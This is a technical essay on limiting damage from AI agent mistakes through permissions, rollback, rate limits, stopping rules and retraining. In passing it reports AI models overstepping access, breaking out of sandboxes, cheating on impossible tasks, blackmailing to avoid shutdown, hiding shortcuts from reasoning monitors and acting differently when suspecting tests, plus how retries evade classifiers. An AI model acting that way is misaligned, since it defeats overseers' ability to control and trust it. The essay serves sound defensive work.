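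Narrow permissions can lower either *p*, the chance of a failure, or *L*, the loss it causes. An agent with no tool for deleting files can't delete the wrong one, so *p* falls. If the agent has the tool but the service rejects its request to delete the wrong file, *L* falls, as it does with a sandbox.

Choosing permissions this narrow takes effort, and agents don't always do it well. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control of the whole cloud account. The automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action. Otherwise, a later mistake by anyone holding that role could have affected everything in the account.

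Limiting which tools an agent can use is often not enough. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AJAR*, give the example of an assistant that must read a landlord's notice and raise a monthly rent payment to 1,200. It needs a tool that changes scheduled payments. If its permission doesn't restrict how it uses the tool, it can also change a different payment or send the rent to another account.

Ajar, the tool they built, measures how much unnecessary access a system leaves open. It uses 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs involving banking, travel and office work. For each task, it generates tool calls that the task doesn't need and records whether the system would allow them. Each call has a weight based on how much harm it could do, from 1 for reading the wrong file to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or another person. The score is

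total weight of the unneeded calls allowed / total weight of all unneeded calls

A system that allows everything scores 1 and one that refuses everything scores 0. Because refusing everything would be useless, the researchers also counted how many legitimate calls each system refused and how many tasks the agent completed with and without it. These are the results when Claude Sonnet 5 made the decisions or wrote the rules:

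| System | Unneeded access left open | Legitimate calls refused | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 8.8% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 41.5% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 0.103 | 22.7% | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 30.9% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.301 | 1.3–2.5% | −3.4 points |

The refusal rate for auto mode comes from a smaller set of calls, on which the other four refused between 5% and 32%.

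For comparison, a simple list of the tools each task needs scored 0.355. A list that also fixed the exact details of each call, using the answer key, scored 0.002 and still allowed about 91% of the calls a task needed. Very narrow permissions are therefore possible in principle, but it is hard to work out what a task needs before the agent has done it.

Progent avoids some of this by updating its rules during the task. For example, once the agent has read about a particular payment, Progent can limit the payment tool to that payment. When Sharma and colleagues turned off the updates, Progent's score rose from 0.103 to 0.161, while the share of necessary calls it allowed hardly changed.

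Auto mode did only slightly better than the simple list of tools, partly because Anthropic built it to block destructive, irreversible or out-of-bounds actions rather than every needless one. The weights already partly adjust for this in its favor. Without them, it allowed 54% of the unneeded calls.

Ajar tests calls that an agent could make, and agents may never make most of them, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of accidents would get through. AgentDojo's own tests confirmed only 27% of the labels that mark a call as needed or unneeded, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules. The gaps among the first four systems in the table are too small to rank them reliably.

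### Making actions reversible

If "photos" is inside the project and the agent is allowed to delete it, the remaining protection is to make the deletion reversible by saving a copy first. Restoring the folder from that copy might take three minutes and cost $2.50, compared with $50 if there is no copy.

Recovery doesn't always work. Let *R* be the cost of a repair and *u* the share of failures that somebody notices in time and can undo. The average loss falls from *L* to

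*uR* + (1 − *u*)*L*

If 90% of the mistaken deletions are recoverable, the average loss is 0.9 × 2.50 + 0.1 × 50 = $7.25, of which $5 comes from folders that can't be restored. Raising the recoverable share, *u*, to 95% would save about $2.40 per mistaken deletion, about twice as much as halving the repair time.

Delayed deletion keeps a deleted folder for a period, such as 30 days, before removing it permanently. It works only if somebody notices the mistake within that time. Version control can restore any version that someone has saved, but it can't restore unsaved work. Checkpoints avoid this problem by saving the state automatically as the agent works.

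A checkpoint may cover less than its users expect. Anthropic warns that the rewind feature in Claude Code restores files Claude changed with its editing tools, but not files changed by shell commands. Agents usually delete folders with a shell command, so rewinding wouldn't bring "photos" back.

Transactions go further by holding changes back until the end of a task. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that works like this:

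1. The agent's edits and deletions go into a separate layer, and the real files stay as they were. The agent sees the files as if its changes had already happened.
2. Messages and other actions that affect the outside world wait in a queue.
3. At the end, the system checks all the changes together.
4. If they pass, it applies them to the real files and sends the messages. Otherwise, it discards both.

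In one test of Cordon, an agent ran a clean-up command that would have deleted many files inside the project. A sandbox would have allowed it because every file was within the sandbox's bounds. The number of pending deletions exceeded a set limit, so Cordon discarded them before any real file was lost.

Chen and colleagues compared rollback methods on five scripted failures, with 15 trials in all. After each rollback, they tested whether the task could continue:

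| Method | Typical rollback time | Differences left behind | Trials that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's ordinary commands failed because they restore only files that git is already tracking and leave behind any the agent created. Adding git's clean command removed those files but didn't restore changed file permissions. The researchers chose the five failures themselves, so the table shows that git can leave gaps but not how often this matters in practice.

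Cordon moderately increased the average time on 45 risky tasks, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, when users approved every flagged action. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

#### Restoring more than files

Running programs can also interfere with a rollback. A program may still have a file's contents from before the rollback in memory, so restoring only the file leaves the two mismatched. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) save files and memory together. They found that a typical step changed only about 0.005% of the stored files and 12% of the memory, so their system saves only the changes. A rollback takes 1.9 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 and 644 milliseconds for two existing sandboxes.

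DeltaBox is for agents that try many solutions and keep going back, so half a second matters. It makes no difference to a person repairing one mistake, but fast checkpoints also make it practical to save after every action, so undoing a mistake loses less of the good work around it.

The agent's own record of the task matters too. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, let agents return to an earlier checkpoint that restores both the files and the agent's context, meaning the text it has in front of it. The agent also gets a note about what went wrong. They tested this with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks:

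| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full rewinding | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Rewinding only part of an agent's state can be worse than not rewinding at all. When the system restored the context but not the files, the agent lost its record of changes that were still in the files. Without the note, it could repeat the same mistake.

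In one task, run with a smaller model, an agent had to repair some software and then catalogue a set of images without altering six deliberately damaged ones. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting and overwrote all six. An agent that could only continue from that point tried to recreate them but couldn't match the originals. Another restarted from scratch 26 times, losing its finished repairs each time, and never met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before the mistake, kept its repairs and finished the task.

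These tasks favor rewinding, because many involve steps that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a more general set of tasks, completion rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. After each attempt, the agents also got feedback on the first requirement they had failed to meet. In everyday work, an agent that deletes the wrong folder may get no such feedback and have no reason to rewind.

#### Undoing a mistake without undoing later work

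The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more likely it is that someone has built on it. Restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later edits, and Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in git and databases. In one test, an agent saved a change to a project, and then a colleague saved another. The usual command for undoing the agent's change removed the colleague's change from the branch and left the agent's in place. In another test, an agent created a database table and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the new row.

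A safer method compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. In these tests, when the agent and the colleague had changed different paragraphs, it removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. If both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The tests were small and used artificial files, and nobody was editing during the rollback. They still show that a rollback needs to remove the mistake without losing later work.

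### Written instructions and enforced limits

Many developers try to prevent accidents by writing rules for the agent. Claude Code, for example, reads a file called CLAUDE.md, which might include the line "never delete the photos folder". The model usually follows such instructions, so they lower *p*. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, adding one sentence about scope eliminated out-of-scope actions. But an instruction doesn't limit the damage when the model misreads or overlooks it.

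*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined how many written security rules Claude Code could enforce with its built-in controls. The study used 481 public CLAUDE.md files found in August 2026. A program picked out 4,661 lines containing words such as "must" or "never", and a language model classed 870 of them as security rules. The model also classified each rule by whether a built-in control could enforce it without extra code. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 lines.

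Only 4.4% of the rules (95% interval 2.6% to 6.7%) had a control that covered them completely. Under looser definitions, the share was 14% to 17%. Claude Code can block the exact command named in "Do not run rails credentials", so that rule has a matching control. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none, because the built-in controls can block commands and file locations but can't check whether a file contains a secret.

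Other rules depend on circumstances that the controls can't detect. A developer can block all deletions in "photos", but can't block only the deletions of images that somebody still needs. Blocking all deletions might be an acceptable substitute, but Yan doesn't count a control as a match if it also blocks many safe actions, so the low figure doesn't mean that enforced limits are useless for the other rules. A sandbox or a saved copy can also reduce the damage when an AI breaks a rule that no control can express.

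The study's search for rule words found only about two-thirds of the security rules in a sample of files, and teams may enforce some rules through separate tools. The study also didn't check whether developers had turned on the available controls. Nothing in a CLAUDE.md file shows which rules the software will enforce, so a developer can easily mistake an instruction for a safeguard.

### The costs of containment

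Setting up containment takes time, which is part of the one-off effort *H* in the hardening formula. OpenAI says the Codex sandbox works immediately on a Mac but needs an extra package on Linux, and some versions of Ubuntu also need a security profile. Settings can also be misleading. Yan notes that a list of allowed websites in Claude Code's sandbox blocks nothing unless a separate setting makes the list strict.

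The larger drawback can be that the limits block legitimate work, which is part of the friction *d*. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under a strict policy that removed administrator access, allowed only certain websites and made most folders read-only. Under the policy, the share of tasks completed fell for every agent, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

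Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible, which explains at most 7.9 percentage points of any agent's loss. The rest of the loss came from tasks that an agent could still have done another way. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they found out only when a command failed. In most of the extra failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. Few agents stopped early.

For GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheaper models, removing administrator access caused most of the drop in success rate. The rate was 71.9% with no restrictions, 56.6% without administrator access and 53.9% under the full policy. The drop could be smaller on an ordinary developer's computer, where agents often work without administrator access anyway.

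These figures give an estimate of *d*. Luna's success rate fell by 18 points under the full policy, and each task cost about $0.02 more to run. If a completed task is worth $5 and takes 200 actions, the policy costs about $0.92 per task, or $0.0046 per action. That is nine times the friction assumed in the earlier example. A policy that removed 90% of the loss in that example would save only $0.0045 per action, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even with no setup cost. Most coding tasks are worth more than $5, which makes the policy even less worthwhile.

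Strict limits like these make more sense when a failure could do a lot of damage. For low-severity failures, it is usually better to choose limits that rarely interfere with ordinary work, such as keeping the agent's edits inside the project folder.

People also loosen limits that get in their way. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had written allow-rules, according to Anthropic. A rule that covers one safe command can be harmless, but most were much broader. About 5% of users had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

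These rules remove prompts but leave a sandbox's limits in place, so a broad rule does less harm when a sandbox is on. But Claude Code's sandbox is optional, and if it is off and the user has allowed every Python program, those programs run without prompts or sandbox limits. Auto mode now ignores the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Limits prevent less of the loss when people loosen them. If a set of limits prevents 90% of the loss in the sessions that use it, but a quarter of sessions run without it, it prevents only about 68% overall. The figure could be lower, because people may be most likely to remove limits for complicated work, where mistakes are also more likely.

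### Harms that nobody can undo

Containment can't take back private data or a message once an outsider has seen it. AgentRewind, for instance, restores files in the agent's workspace but can't undo a request to an outside service.

Irreversible tools are common, even though irreversible actions seem to be rare. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use, and 203 of them changed something. They classed 115 of those 203, or 57%, as irreversible. They counted deliberately sending any content to outsiders as irreversible. The ratings are drafts, and when one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI help, only about half of the new ratings matched the originals.

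Little research covers how to undo such actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works described any way to roll something back. Methods for reversing effects on the outside world, such as payments, were even rarer.

Cordon holds messages in a queue, which leaves time to cancel them, but this helps only if a person or a check spots the mistake before they go out. Narrow permissions can help even if nobody notices the mistake. An agent that can save drafts but not send them may still address one to the wrong customer, but the message stays in the drafts folder until a person sends it.

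## Rate limits and stopping rules

Sandboxes and saved copies reduce the damage from a single mistake, but an agent stuck in a loop can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. A rate limit caps the number of repeats, and nobody has to judge which actions are mistakes.

### The token bucket

A fixed hourly limit, such as 10 deletions, can block harmless work because agents often work in bursts. A harmless clean-up might need 15 deletions in one minute and none for the rest of the day. If the count resets every hour, the limit also allows 10 deletions at 1:59 and another 10 at 2:00.

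Network engineers use a more flexible method called a token bucket:

1. The bucket starts with *b* tokens, which is also the most it can hold.
2. Each action uses one token.
3. New tokens arrive at a steady rate of *g* per hour, and any that don't fit are lost.
4. When the bucket is empty, the agent has to wait for the next token.

These tokens are only a way of counting and have nothing to do with the units of text that model providers charge for.

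*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, describes three ways to treat something that arrives when the bucket is empty: delay it, refuse it, or mark it and let it through. Delaying a deletion gives people time to cancel it. Marking it helps a reviewer find it later but doesn't limit how many deletions go through. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket that controls how fast customers can use its models. This can slow a runaway agent but doesn't count deletions.

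### How much a runaway agent can cost

In a period of length *D*, an agent can take at most *b* + *gD* actions, because the bucket holds at most *b* tokens at the start and *gD* more arrive during the period. Shenker, Partridge and Guerin (1997), in *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service*, set the same limit for internet traffic and require it to hold over every period. For agents, the limit therefore holds no matter when the failure starts.

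If *D* is the response time and no action costs more than *L*, the loss is at most

(*b* + *gD*) × *L*

Suppose an agent can delete 20 files at once and 10 more per hour, each wrong deletion costs $5, and someone stops the agent after four hours. The agent can delete at most 20 + 10 × 4 = 60 files, which would cost $300 if every deletion were wrong. Without a limit, an agent that wrongly deleted one file per second would delete 14,400 files in the same time, at a cost of $72,000.

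Faster review and a tighter limit can replace each other, because the formula multiplies *g* by *D*. This table shows the worst-case loss with 20 deletions allowed at once:

| Response time | 5 more per hour | 10 more per hour | 20 more per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $125 | $150 | $200 |
| 4 hours | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| 24 hours | $700 | $1,300 | $2,500 |

A team with a four-hour response time and a limit of 10 deletions per hour could reduce the worst case to $200 by halving either one. Faster review takes more staff time, while a tighter limit delays more legitimate work. Neither change can bring the worst case below $100, the cost of the first 20 deletions.

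Responses can take much longer than people expect. If an agent goes wrong at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody checks until 9 a.m. on Monday, it can delete 650 files, costing $3,250. A second bucket can limit the damage over such long gaps. The textbook chapter describes pairs in which a small, fast bucket controls short bursts and a larger, slower one controls the average. Adding a bucket that holds 50 tokens and gains 2.5 per hour leaves the four-hour limit at 60 deletions but cuts the weekend's losses to just over $1,000.

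Random sampling may be too slow for a four-hour response. In the earlier example, a reviewer who checked 1% of actions caught a shared fault only after about 120 failures, which would take ten hours at these limits. A tighter limit would only make the reviewer wait longer for the same 120 failures. An alert when the bucket runs empty is much faster. At one deletion per second, it would go out after about 20 seconds, and *D* would then depend mainly on how quickly a person responded.

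### Limits on totals

A token bucket keeps refilling, so the possible loss grows for as long as nobody responds. A cumulative cap limits the loss regardless of response time. If an agent can delete at most 40 files per task, a runaway task can't cost more than $200 at $5 per file, even if nobody looks at it for a month. But the cap also stops a long task that is going well.

Spending caps are the most common example. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overspending, drawn from public problem reports filed between 2023 and 2026. One user lost about $2,150. Another spent $235 on Claude Code in four days; a cap of $20 a day would have limited that to $80. Khan's wider collection has 110 reports, 67 of them from 2025 and early 2026. Retry loops were the largest group by cause, with 27, though the two people who sorted the reports agreed only moderately. Khan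 searched for such reports, so they don't show how common overspending is.

Whether a spending cap works also depends on what it counts and when. Developers sometimes limit the number of steps an agent can take and treat that as a spending cap, but steps vary widely in cost. Khan tested several tools with a deliberately low cap of $0.0054. Agents with only a step limit spent up to 1,395% of it. Tools that added up the cost after each call allowed one call too many. Khan's own tool, which never exceeded the cap, estimates the most a call could cost, sets that amount aside and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it.

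The tool's default estimates averaged about six times the real cost. It returns the unused money after each call, but near the end of a budget it can still block a call that the remaining budget would have covered. Its estimates can also be too low for models that charge for hidden reasoning.

Claude Code has a dollar cap for runs with nobody there to answer prompts. LinuxJedi's *When the Docs Fall Short* points out that Anthropic's description of the cap did not specify whether the program that started the run gets an error when the run reaches the cap. Without an error, that program may treat half-finished work as complete.

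*Persistent Billable State* (2026) combines several caps on tool calls. Its strict, moderate and relaxed settings allow 10, 15 and 30 tool calls in total, and 3, 5 and 10 consecutive turns with tool calls, respectively. A separate limit stops further calls once their total cost passes a threshold, but it can't undo the call that passed it.

### Limits on failures

A circuit breaker counts failures and stops the system when there are too many. virtualagentics' *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes one for an AI tool that depends on outside model providers. Normally the breaker is "closed" and requests go through. After five failures in a row it "opens" and blocks all requests for 60 seconds. It then becomes "half-open" and tries again. A success closes it, and a failure opens it again.

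Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar rule. If the classifier that reviews actions denies three in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, any allowed action currently resets the count of consecutive denials but not the total. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next prompt, so the protection depends on that one decision. People approve nearly all prompts, though they may look more carefully at one that follows a series of denials.

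When Anthropic first described the rule, reaching either limit ended a run if there was no user to ask. Now the denied action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. That prevents a few false alarms from ending a long overnight job, but the rule no longer stops an agent that keeps trying something it shouldn't.

Stopping matters because every retry gives a bad action another chance to get past an imperfect check. Suppose an agent keeps trying variations of one bad action, and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20.

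OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a slightly different rule for Codex. It ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. Because only recent reviews count, denials don't keep adding up over a long turn. But an agent that makes one bad request in every ten could continue indefinitely under Codex's rule, while Claude Code's would stop it after about 200 reviewed actions, assuming the checks caught every bad request.

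### How often false alarms trigger the rule

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, it takes an average of 20/0.004 = 5,000 harmless reviewed actions to produce 20 false denials. A session with 200 reviewed actions would average 0.8 false denials, so they alone would almost never stop it.

If errors are independent and the classifier wrongly denies 0.4% of harmless actions, the chance that it denies three given harmless actions in a row is 0.004³, or about 6 in 100 million. An agent would take about 16 million harmless reviewed actions, on average, before this happened. At 83% recall, the classifier would deny three bad actions in a row 57% of the time. Three denials in a row would therefore be very strong evidence of a real problem.

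But real errors cluster. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. For example, if it has no information that a storage site belongs to the company, it may deny every upload there. The agent also adds to the clustering because it often tries something similar after a denial, and the classifier may deny that for the same reason.

Suppose the overall false positive rate is still 0.4%, but half of all false denials are followed by another. The chance of three false denials in three given actions rises to 0.004 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 1,000. A run of three would then occur about once every 2,000 harmless reviewed actions instead of once every 16 million. Someone who sees the rule trigger should check whether the classifier is missing information before assuming the agent has gone wrong.

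Even single denials are hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone would produce that figure if each session had about 26 reviewed actions, assuming a 0.4% false positive rate and independent errors.

### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, an approach to running large online services that began at Google, applies a stopping rule to a whole system. The team decides in advance what failure rate it will tolerate. The number of failures this allows over a period, such as a month, is called the error budget. If failures use up this budget, the team stops new releases and works on reliability until the service is back within its target.

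For AI agents, a release could be a new model, a change to shared instructions or a wider set of permissions. Suppose a team tolerates one failure per 1,000 actions and its agents take 10 million actions a month. Its monthly budget is 10,000 failures, or $50,000 if each failure costs $5. If new instructions triple the failure rate, the agents use up that budget in about ten days. The team then makes only fixes, which could include restoring the old instructions.

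A team can also use an error budget to decide when it doesn't need to act. If the agents have caused 4,000 failures by the end of the month, the team can keep releasing changes without treating each failure as an emergency. This works only if the failures are minor, so the team needs a separate rule for severe ones.

Online services can usually count failed requests automatically, but a team running agents often has to estimate the number of failures from a sample. If the team reviews 10,000 random actions a month and the true rate is one in 1,000, it will find 10 failures on average but could easily find anywhere from 4 to 17. Stopping releases because of 12 failures would often be a mistake. Stopping releases also helps only if they are causing the failures. If the rate has risen because people are giving the agents harder work, the team has to change something else.

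### What limits can't do

A cap on the number of actions doesn't limit how much harm each one can do. The $300 worst case assumed that no deletion costs more than $5. If each could cost $10,000, the worst case for 60 deletions would be $600,000.

A single command can also do a lot of damage. In a case at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a computer cluster). It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A limit of 20 commands might not have helped, because one command can affect every pod. Limiting the number of things that commands affect is safer. Network engineers do something similar when they require one token per byte rather than per message, so a large message uses more of the allowance. Under the same rule, a command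 that deletes 500 files would need 500 tokens.

Splitting work across agents or accounts weakens a limit. If 50 agents each have their own bucket, the worst case over four hours rises from 60 deletions and $300 to 3,000 deletions and $15,000. Senders in ordinary network traffic rarely all reach their limits at once, but agents might, because a common-cause failure such as a wrong shared instruction can affect all of them.

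The solution is a shared limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one token bucket for all agents that use the same access key, along with separate budgets for each task and user. Without those budgets, one runaway agent could use up everyone's allowance. In the textbook chapter's example, two senders have their own buckets of 200 and 300 tokens and share a bucket of 400. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* explains that its limits apply to a whole organization, so starting more agents within it doesn't raise them.

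Agents that share a limit also have to update it one at a time. Otherwise, two agents can both see $1 left and both spend it, for a total of $2. When Khan ran agents in parallel on a shared budget, they overspent in all 30 trials without a lock that made each agent wait its turn, and never overspent with one.

Limits also block legitimate bursts. Under the example limit, deleting 500 old files would take 48 hours. The relaxed setting in *Persistent Billable State* allows 30 tool calls, so it would end a 200-action coding session early. One solution is to keep the limit low and let a person raise it for a particular task. Suppose a team deletes 100 files at once every week. If each approval takes a minute, the approvals cost about $43 a year at $50 an hour. Raising the burst allowance from 20 to 100 would avoid that cost but add $400 to the worst-case loss. If a runaway agent would use the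 whole allowance, the approvals are worth the cost if a runaway is likely at least once every nine years or so.

Rate limits do little about failures spread thinly over many sessions. In the running example, a session of 200 actions usually has no failures or just one. An agent that deletes one wrong file and then carries on normally stays well below a limit of 20.

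## Making failures rarer at the source

Failures spread thinly over many sessions rarely trigger a rate limit, but a better model, clearer instructions or a better division of work among agents can make them less common. These changes lower *p*, the failure rate, for every later action, including those nobody would have checked.

A lower failure rate also weakens the case for checking. In the running example, one action in 1,000 fails, and an automated check breaks even at a failure rate of about one in 1,400. A new model that fails half as often would save $25,000 over 10 million actions, more than twice what the check was saving. With that model, an equally accurate check would lose about $9,200, so the team should turn it off unless an average failure costs more than about $7.

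A fix to the model also reaches everyone who uses it. If halving the failure rate is worth $0.0025 per action, a team whose agents take 10 million actions could justify spending up to $25,000 on it. A developer whose customers' agents take 10 billion actions could justify up to $25 million, as long as customers will pay for the reliability.

### How much a new model can help

In November 2026 Anthropic reported how often its models, when placed in a deliberately weakened sandbox, used credentials (such as passwords and access keys) or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 3.3%. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers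 a report that similarly found that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Like Qu and colleagues, Anthropic built its scenarios to provoke failures, so neither 39% nor 3.1% is a failure rate for ordinary work. The rate in ordinary work also depends on how often similar temptations come up. If one action in 10,000 involved such a temptation, the older model would overstep in about 39 of every million actions and the newer one in about 3.

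The ratio of the two models' failure rates may carry over better than the rates themselves. If the new model failed about one-thirteenth as often in the running example, 10 million actions would produce about 800 failures, costing $4,000. Checking every action would cost $30,000 in model calls and false alarms, so it would pay for itself only if an average failure cost more than about $45, up from $3.60 with the old model.

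But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Suppose the model suspected a test in 90% of scenarios and never overstepped in those. An overall rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of 31% in the remaining scenarios, not much better than Mythos 5. Nothing shows that this happened, and Opus 5.5's result is some evidence against it, since that model scored almost as well while presumably voicing less suspicion. Comparing scenarios with and without voiced suspicion would be more informative than the overall rate.

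### Better instructions

A team that can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, one added sentence about scope eliminated out-of-scope actions, but instructions don't always help. *Reward Hacking* summarises tests in which Anthropic gave models tasks that were impossible to do honestly, with and without an instruction not to cheat:

| Model and task | Cheated without the instruction | Cheated with it |
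|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, using a graphical interface | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The increase in the last row may be chance. Still, a team that writes a new rule should test it on the model it uses and the kind of work it does, and test it again after switching models.

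Instructions also cost money, because the model processes them before every action. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that price, a 30-token sentence costs $0.00024 per action. If a failure costs $5, the sentence covers its cost if it prevents one failure in about every 21,000 actions. A 2,000-token list of rules costs $0.016 per action, about three times the expected loss in the running example. Even with a 90% discount for repeated text, the list would have to prevent about a third of all failures to cover its cost.

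### Whether training carries over to other work

Retraining can lower the failure rate without adding to the instructions, but it may help only in situations like those in the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

*Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training a model on examples of good responses, in cases much like those in a blackmail test, cut its blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the same responses also included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3%. Training on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour.

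The researchers also trained a model on examples of advising users who faced ethical dilemmas. Because the user, not the model, had the dilemma, the model couldn't do well on the test by memorising similar cases, but its misbehaviour on the test still fell to about zero. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases that imitated the test, and the improvement carried over to other situations. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

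Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that carry over, in experiments on older models, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. Blackmail is very different from deleting the wrong branch, so the experiments don't show that training on reasons makes honest mistakes less common.

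Earlier training can also change what a model learns from a correction. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Corrections that work on one model may therefore work less well on its successor.

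An average failure rate can hide uneven improvement from someone deciding whether to keep a check. Suppose retraining removes 90% of failures in half of an agent's work and none in the other half. The overall rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00055, which is below the break-even rate, so checking every action now costs more than it saves. But the rate in the unimproved half is still 0.001, and checking only that half would save about $5,750 over 10 million actions.

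### Training on the failures that reviewers find

Reviewing finished work produces examples of failures, and retraining the agent on them can improve its average behaviour over time. But the agent may learn to avoid being flagged without making fewer mistakes.

This happened at Google when a training run mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut here is a way to score well without properly doing the task. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

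Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also says that features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. Anyone judging progress by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the work was probably getting worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

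The change would lower the maximum recall from 88.8% to 63.6% for a reviewer who relies only on that reasoning. In the running example, checking stops being worthwhile when recall falls below 60%, so the check would lose nearly all its value.

Penalising only what a model does avoids this particular problem, but not every problem with an imperfect check. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses training that rewards an agent for completing a task and penalises it when a monitor detects a violation. In the simplest version, let *G* be the extra reward from breaking a rule, *r* the monitor's recall and *P* the penalty. Training favours breaking the rule when

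*G* > *rP*

If the monitor catches 83% of violations, a penalty of a little over 1.2 times the gain is enough to deter them. If it catches only 10% of a subtler kind, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. If all penalties were that high, false alarms would strongly discourage acceptable actions. Baum argues that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive.

Recall can also fall without any such incentive, simply because training works best on the failures reviewers can see. Suppose half of an agent's 10,000 failures are obvious and the other half are subtle, and a check catches 95% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Retraining on what it catches removes 90% of the obvious failures but only 20% of the subtle ones:

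| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious failures | 5,000 | 500 |
| Subtle failures | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Failures caught | 6,250 | 1,675 |
| Recall | 62.5% | 37% |

The agent has 55% fewer failures, but the number caught has fallen by 73%, which exaggerates the improvement. A team that still assumed 62.5% recall would estimate that 2,680 failures remained, when the true number is 4,500. The team should therefore measure recall again after retraining, and have people review a random sample that is never used for training.

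False alarms also cause problems in training. In the earlier sampling example, a judge flagged 500 actions, and a person confirmed only 100 as failures. Training the agent on all 500 as bad examples would mostly teach it to avoid acceptable actions, so having a person read them first is worth the $250.

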